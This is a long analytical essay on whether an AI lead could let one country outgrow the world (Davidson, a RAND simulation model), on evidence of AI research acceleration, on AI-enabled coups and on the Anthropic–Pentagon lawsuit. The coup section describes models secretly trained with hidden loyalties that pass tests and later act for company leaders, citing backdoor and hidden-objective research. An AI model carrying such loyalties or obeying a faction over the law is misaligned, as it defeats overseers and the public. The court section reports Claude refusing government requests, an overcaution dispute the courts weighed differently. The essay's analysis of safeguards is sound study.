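AGI might change this, provided it came with robots that could do physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson represents this with the equation

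Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001 for both. The leader initially grows at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

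| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The leader's share rises by nine percentage points in the first ten years and by seven in the last year. The equation gives the leader infinite output before the end of the 17th year, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson's argument requires the equation to hold only until output is doubling every couple of years. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

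One of several objections he considers is that, if countries trade freely, relative growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that level by leading in AI, and the United States and its allies together already exceed it.

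No country can make everything it needs, either. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to work out how to build the chipmaking machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. In Davidson's example, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, so their shares stay the same. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If its output were doubling every year, the leader would soon make up the loss.

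Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to invent, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. In the numerical example, if copying raised the follower's k from 0.001 to 0.0015, both economies would start out growing at 6%, and the follower would keep its 40% share for as long as the equation held.

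Diffusion would also be hard to prevent. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might, for example, teach German workers to build advanced robots in a German factory, and those robots would then build more there. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own country richer.

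Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Davidson thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the government might also attempt it.

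Members of such a bloc might worry about being left behind themselves. If 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country could stop its regions from breaking away.

A country could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have by far the largest economy. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take 90% of those resources or only about 60%. If it took only about 60%, expanding into space would preserve its lead but not enlarge it.

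### RAND's model of a widening lead

A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot catch up. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a model to find out when this would happen. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in three things:

- technology, meaning how good their AI systems are
- deployment, meaning how widely their economies use those systems
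- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run them.

A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, matters when investment responds slowly. Together these gaps determine how much richer the leader is.

Each gap affects the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that help improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, some of which pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, copying and catch-up investment tend to close all the gaps.

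The simplest case is one in which hardware is plentiful, investment responds quickly and the leader's original head start has ended. If x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale, then

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own, β is the strength of learning from deployment, and ρ is how strongly better technology affects deployment. For example, if a is 0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, half of it disappears in about five years.

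When a and b are both positive, the gaps shrink if ab is greater than βρ and widen if ab is smaller. This is because a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/b, which can sustain a technology gap of βρ/(ab). If βρ/(ab) is less than 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the one before and the lead fades, while if it is more than 1, each round is stronger and the lead grows.

Suppose both gaps would close at 0.2 a year. With feedbacks of 0.1 each, ab is 0.04, which exceeds βρ at 0.01, so the follower catches up. With feedbacks of 0.9 each, βρ is 0.81 and the follower falls further behind. Sytsma calls this case a flywheel, and it can happen even while the leader's technology keeps spreading.

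An intelligence explosion corresponds to a negative value of a. The technology gap then widens by itself, and in this model the lead always grows, however weak the other feedbacks are.

A hardware shortage can slow the leader, since it cannot use more AI than it has chips to run. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the shortage hurts the follower more, and the hardware becomes what Sytsma calls a moat. Slow investment delays this process but does not reverse it.

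In the simple case, whether a lead grows or fades depends on how strong the feedbacks are, not on how large the lead was to begin with. This makes the model useful for thinking about historical cases as well as AI, because it separates how far ahead someone is from whether the gap is closing.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values chosen at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and combined each with fast or slow investment. After 20 simulated years, he checked whether the leader's income had reached 100 times the follower's. If the two blocs started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

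The table averages the results for fast and slow investment.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead widens, but stays below 100 times | Lead reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the runs in the middle column, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

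These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so it would be a mistake to read them as probabilities. In the simulations, the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself could be anything from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, with every value equally likely. Positive rates, which represent an intelligence explosion, make up 62.5% of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing progress built in.

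In 1,942 of those runs, or nearly 80%, the leader built a hundredfold lead in wealth. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, the lead faded in more than half and reached a hundredfold in only 82. Nearly all of those 82 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. According to RAND, the median time to a hundredfold lead was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took only 3 years.

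The upper limit of 0.5 also rests on rough guesses. Sytsma began with an estimate that AI software currently doubles its efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would make this four times faster, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. That gives

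0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which he rounded down. The quarter is crucial, because how much a leader can keep to itself is exactly what people disagree about, and he chose the figure for simplicity.

Several other assumptions affect the results:

- AI can do everything that human workers can do, and its owners can deploy it reliably without losing control of it.
- There are only two blocs, so third countries cannot form alliances or balance against the leader.
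- The blocs do not trade goods with each other.
- The strength of each feedback stays constant however large the gap becomes.

The last of these makes runaway growth easier. Sytsma notes that if copying became faster as the gap widened, the lead might level off, though at a very large size. He also finds that a decisive economic advantage could still arise if AI were an imperfect substitute for people. The model covers only income, and he leaves open whether a much richer bloc could turn its wealth into political or military control. Nuclear weapons could still protect a poor country.

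### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two responses by the follower, each beginning when the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains so that it can neither improve its AI nor expand its use quickly. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, purchasing rules and limits on market access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries.

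The figures below are the percentages of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within 20 years.

| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works well without an intelligence explosion because it weakens several feedbacks at once, which is often enough to make the gap start closing. If there is an explosion, denial mostly affects the later stages of the process, while the leader's AI keeps improving itself. Acting earlier helps, but even then strong denial prevented only about a quarter of these outcomes.

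These results are probably too favourable to the follower. The simulation applies restrictions to the leader without modelling how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could impose them. Denial would be most realistic if the follower or its allies controlled something essential, such as chipmaking equipment.

### Is AI research accelerating?

The most important question RAND's model raises is whether AI progress reinforces itself. Until recently there was little direct evidence. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power and staff numbers.

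METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

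Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removal makes the estimate harder to trust, but also suggests that Anthropic thinks it has secrets worth keeping from competitors.

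In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By November, its agents were completing 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers were also writing more code and running more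 experiments, though the company doubts that overall progress has sped up by as much.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

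Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C) matter equally, so that

rate of discovery = √(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first, so each new one requires more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

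That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. But the test scores provide separate evidence of acceleration. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

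Faster progress alone does not make a lead grow. METR found that progress was 1.4 times as fast as before across all developers, and 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic alone. If that difference is real, it is consistent with a growing lead. But METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three or four months, and that lag has not clearly lengthened. But if progress is twice as fast, three months now bring as much improvement as six did before, so a follower that stays three months behind might be falling further behind in ability.

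### Compute, factories and institutions

The acceleration could still run into limits. The UK's AI Security Institute defines recursive self-improvement as the complete automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. Its *Technical primer* says it is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Computing power for experiments is the most immediate limit. Cotra's formula assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of it, which may be too optimistic. Suppose instead that a project spends half its time waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten. Doing the rest of the work ten times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and even doing it instantly would only double the project's speed. A company could escape this limit by learning as much from smaller or fewer experiments, and AI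 might help it do so.

Diminishing returns are another limit. Before AI sped up research, companies kept a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more computing power. AI has to add more and more labour to maintain a faster pace. This has not stopped the acceleration so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent the acceleration from continuing. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence, and a limit might not be visible until a company reached it.

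Factories are slower to change than software. RAND uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A software lead could therefore grow very large before the leader had enough hardware to use it throughout the economy. Aschenbrenner and others expect robots to shorten these times eventually, but the first robots must come from existing factories.

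These limits would not necessarily help the follower. If computing power holds back research, the country with the most chips has an advantage. That advantage would last for years, because a rival cannot copy chip factories as it can software, and building its own is slow. The follower benefits more from limits that apply only at the frontier, such as the growing difficulty of new discoveries, because it can copy discoveries the leader has already made.

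Organisations can also be slow to use the technology they have. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Outside the AI companies, managers, regulators and military officers would have to change how they work, as naval captains did when radio was introduced. A government willing to give AI systems more authority could move faster, but at a greater risk of losing control.

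### Other ways to gain or lose from AGI

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects neither the United States nor China to become dominant automatically by building AGI. The country that had it would still need to use it for valuable tasks, and at a lower cost than the alternatives. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance between them:

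1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the information that people around the world receive
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the other changes.

Davidson and Sytsma deal mainly with the first. The others could strengthen a leading country or weaken it. A government might get rich from AGI and then lose control of the AGI systems, or face unrest from citizens who had lost their jobs. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, partly to keep the country from dividing.

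China may also have different AI goals from the United States. CNAS finds that AGI, the central goal in Silicon Valley, is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not its central goal and may never be. In RAND's model, a country could gain a lasting advantage by using good AI widely and building a lot of hardware, even without the best models. China has already shown that it can do both on a large scale.

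CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This would make sense only if copying could still work after one side had pulled ahead. The United States would also have to notice in time that it had fallen behind. CNAS warns that there may be no single, visible moment when AGI arrives. In RAND's simulations, a follower that waited for clear proof of a widening gap often waited too long.

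## Could AI let a few people control a state?

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay, and taxpayers can hide their money or demand something in return, so early modern kings had to bargain with assemblies, lenders and military contractors. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people. A lead in AI could then give its holder power over fellow citizens as well as foreign rivals.

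South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, lacked this cooperation in December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 legislators had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers had also broken in but did not stop the vote. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

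### Mass armies and the vote

In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that elites shared power with ordinary people when they needed large numbers of them to fight, and that democracy often decayed when the need passed. In ancient Athens, poor citizens rowed the warships and could vote in the assembly. Rulers who could hire mercenaries had less reason to share power.

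Armies grew enormously in the nineteenth century. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, use data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to find out why. They attribute the growth to railways, which let states field and supply huge forces, and find little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point. Their study does not explain the spread of rights, but most European men gained the vote during the same era.

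Sometimes people explicitly linked military service to the right to vote. Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". Nearly all Swedish men got the vote in 1909. Britain followed in 1918, after a war in which many of its soldiers had not been able to vote. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

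But conscription did not always bring political rights. Japan introduced it in 1873 but did not give all men the vote until 1925. In the German Empire all men could vote for the parliament, but ministers answered to the emperor. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War under one of the harshest dictatorships of the century. Propaganda, the secret police and fear of the invader kept them fighting. Some people also gained political rights without military service, as women in New Zealand did when they won the vote in 1893.

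Factories, schools and trade unions also spread in the age of mass armies, so the effect of military service is hard to isolate. Service probably helped people most where they could already organise and make demands.

Mass armies have since become less common. Onorato and colleagues think this is because precision weapons can deliver explosive force from a distance. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Rights may therefore survive after the conditions that produced them are gone. However, the American government still needed volunteers, officials and taxpayers, so this case is a fairly weak test of that idea.

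Oil-rich states show what can happen when a government depends less on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross finds in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. A ruler with plenty of oil still needs soldiers and police, whom advanced AI might replace.

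### How AI could replace human cooperation

*How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the notes to an 80,000 Hours interview, argues that the Industrial Revolution helped democracies because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use the new technology, and that AGI will probably reverse this. The fullest version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

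In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson starts with coups that don't involve AI, which often begin with only a few military units. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to seize broadcasting stations and make success look inevitable. They fail if enough people refuse to go along early on and others notice.

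A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs N people, and each has an independent probability p of exposing or blocking it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^N

If each participant independently has a 1% chance of stopping a plot, one that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of going ahead, while one that needs ten has about a 90% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, because real people influence one another. But if AI could do most of the work, the plotters would have far fewer people to persuade or deceive.

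A head of state could use AI to take control of the state openly, by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey only the leader. This would require robots that could hold buildings and control crowds, and AI officials that could keep the government running if human ones went on strike. Someone would also have to make the systems put the leader's orders above the law. The leader could defend each step as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival, so there might be no single moment when people realised a coup was under way.

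The leaders of an AI company have no army, but they could build hidden loyalties into the models they sell. Such a model would behave normally in every test, then act for those leaders once the armed forces had put it in their weapons. A coup can succeed with only a few units if the others stay out of the fight, so not every weapon would need the model. If AI systems did most AI research, a model with a hidden loyalty could also build it into later models.

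Secretly training an AI to be loyal to a few people would require control over training, very few colleagues who might notice, and tests too weak to find the loyalty. The evidence on testing is mixed. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

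In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its parameters or training data, did not. This suggests that inspectors need a lot of access. Someone plotting to control a state might also hide a model's loyalty more carefully than these researchers hid the goal.

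A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself. It would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers, propagandists and weapons designers, and could use the models to gain influence until it could take over the state. The group would need a large lead over everyone else, enough hardware to run many copies of the models, and no effective supervision.

Public models from the leading companies are too closely matched to give anyone that kind of lead today, so this danger depends mainly on an intelligence explosion or on secret models. The cryptography findings of December 2026 show that a company can have a capability that most of the world does not know exists, and a group seeking power could have kept it secret.

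### What could stop a small group?

Competition among AI companies is one of the main protections. If several companies have similar models, none has exclusive access, and each can test the others' products for hidden loyalties. The American military already deals with several suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's close relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

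Competition among AI companies protects a country much better against a rogue company than against its own government. A president who controlled the armed forces could buy AI from every supplier and give all of it the same orders. If one company refused, the others could replace it.

A company that tried to take over a state would also need physical force. A data centre has no soldiers, and the authorities can cut off its electricity. To build an army of robots, the company would need factories, materials and several years without being investigated. The need for force makes a takeover by a company much harder, but it is little protection against a president or general who already has an army and only needs it to obey.

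Slow military adoption of AI should also help. The American armed forces have struggled to adopt even cheap drones, and no country is close to replacing its infantry. Human soldiers will probably be able to refuse orders for years after AI can match people at office work. But plotters would not need to replace the entire army, and software can replace intelligence analysts and civil servants without any robots. Surveillance could change especially sharply, because it used to require huge numbers of people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers for a population of 16 million. AI could read everyone's messages without relying on so many people.

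Courts and legislatures can declare an order illegal, as South Korea's parliament did, but their decisions matter only because police, officials and soldiers usually follow them. AI systems could follow these decisions too, perhaps more reliably than people do, but only if whoever controlled their training wanted them to.

People who resisted a coup might have AI too. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and they could help citizens organise, detect propaganda and find evidence of a plot. But the government would have far more hardware and could shut down data centres or networks its opponents depended on. Open-weight models therefore seem more useful for exposing a plot than for defeating an army once a coup has begun.

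The plotters would also be taking a large risk. If they replaced their soldiers with AI systems that turned out to have different goals, no loyal human force would be left to stop those systems. This might deter a cautious plotter, but perhaps not a desperate or overconfident one.

Together, these obstacles make a sudden coup in a large democracy unlikely with today's AI. They do less to stop a leader who already holds office and removes one check at a time, because that leader starts with legal authority, an army and a budget.

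### Proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend several measures for AI companies and governments:

- Companies should publish rules for how their models behave, train the models to refuse to help with coups, and apply the rules to their own executives.
- Independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, with enough access to the training process to find them.
- Companies should disclose what their strongest models can do and how much computing power they use internally. Several groups, including people who oversee the government, should have access to those models.
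- Military AI should obey the law, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.
- Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and should avoid putting all advanced AI development in one central project unless other dangers make that necessary.

Buying AI from several companies would limit the damage from a hidden loyalty in any one company's models. Sharing access with a legislature or an independent watchdog would help guard against both companies and presidents, because these overseers would have tools as good as those of the people they oversee.

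Some of these measures conflict with other kinds of safety. A model that can help design weapons or break into computers becomes easier to steal or misuse as more people get access to it. A single secure national project might better protect such a model from foreign spies, but the few people running it would have the exclusive access that the report warns about. Giving outside auditors access to a model without letting them copy it would avoid some of this conflict.

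It is also hard to decide what a military model should refuse. A rule against helping with an obvious coup is fairly uncontroversial, but in a real crisis each side may claim to be defending the constitution. A model that refuses too little is no substitute for a soldier's conscience, while one that refuses too much gives its developer some control over the armed forces that nobody voted for. The report suggests agreeing on the rules early, while nobody knows who would benefit from breaking them.

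### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court after a dispute over limits on the military's use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Both uses would reduce a government's dependence on human soldiers and informers, though no court found that anyone was planning a coup.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two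 bans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

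Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be extremely serious. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

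Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". His under secretary, Emil Michael, objected that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, and warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. Thayer thinks a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates dangerous uncertainty by keeping control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

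Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions within a month.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
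| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most of its claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Once Claude is running on military systems, the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude existed only in the contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin rejected the idea that the government can punish a company mainly for criticising it.

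She also thought the government's behaviour contradicted its claims. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit paid more attention to the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern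 that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

The two courts therefore disagreed about facts as well as law. The San Francisco order describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin saw nothing in the record to suggest malice.

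Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in Washington. Every supplier's models are unpredictable, which is a good reason to be careful with AI in weapons but does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's. The majority's argument about the refused contract term is more specific to the company. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

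Lin's decision blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Washington ruling still let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, including for intelligence analysis in the Maven targeting system. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), but it took longer because Claude was part of so many systems. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

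On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He notes that the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

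The dispute shows that a single company can do little to restrain a government that has other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Replacing Claude took about seven months, so the company's refusal inconvenienced the military but did not determine what it may do with AI. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that people at the replacement companies might also object to some uses. If AI takes over more of their work, those objections will matter less.

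The Pentagon's argument about accountability is also serious. A company that could veto military operations would have a lot of power, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about company leaders as much as about presidents. But letting the government decide on every lawful use is a safeguard only if the law is adequate and someone independent enforces it. Even Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its AI supplier. If Anthropic wins its appeal, it will have more protection from punishment, but Congress would still have to pass a law to make the company's two limits binding on the whole military.
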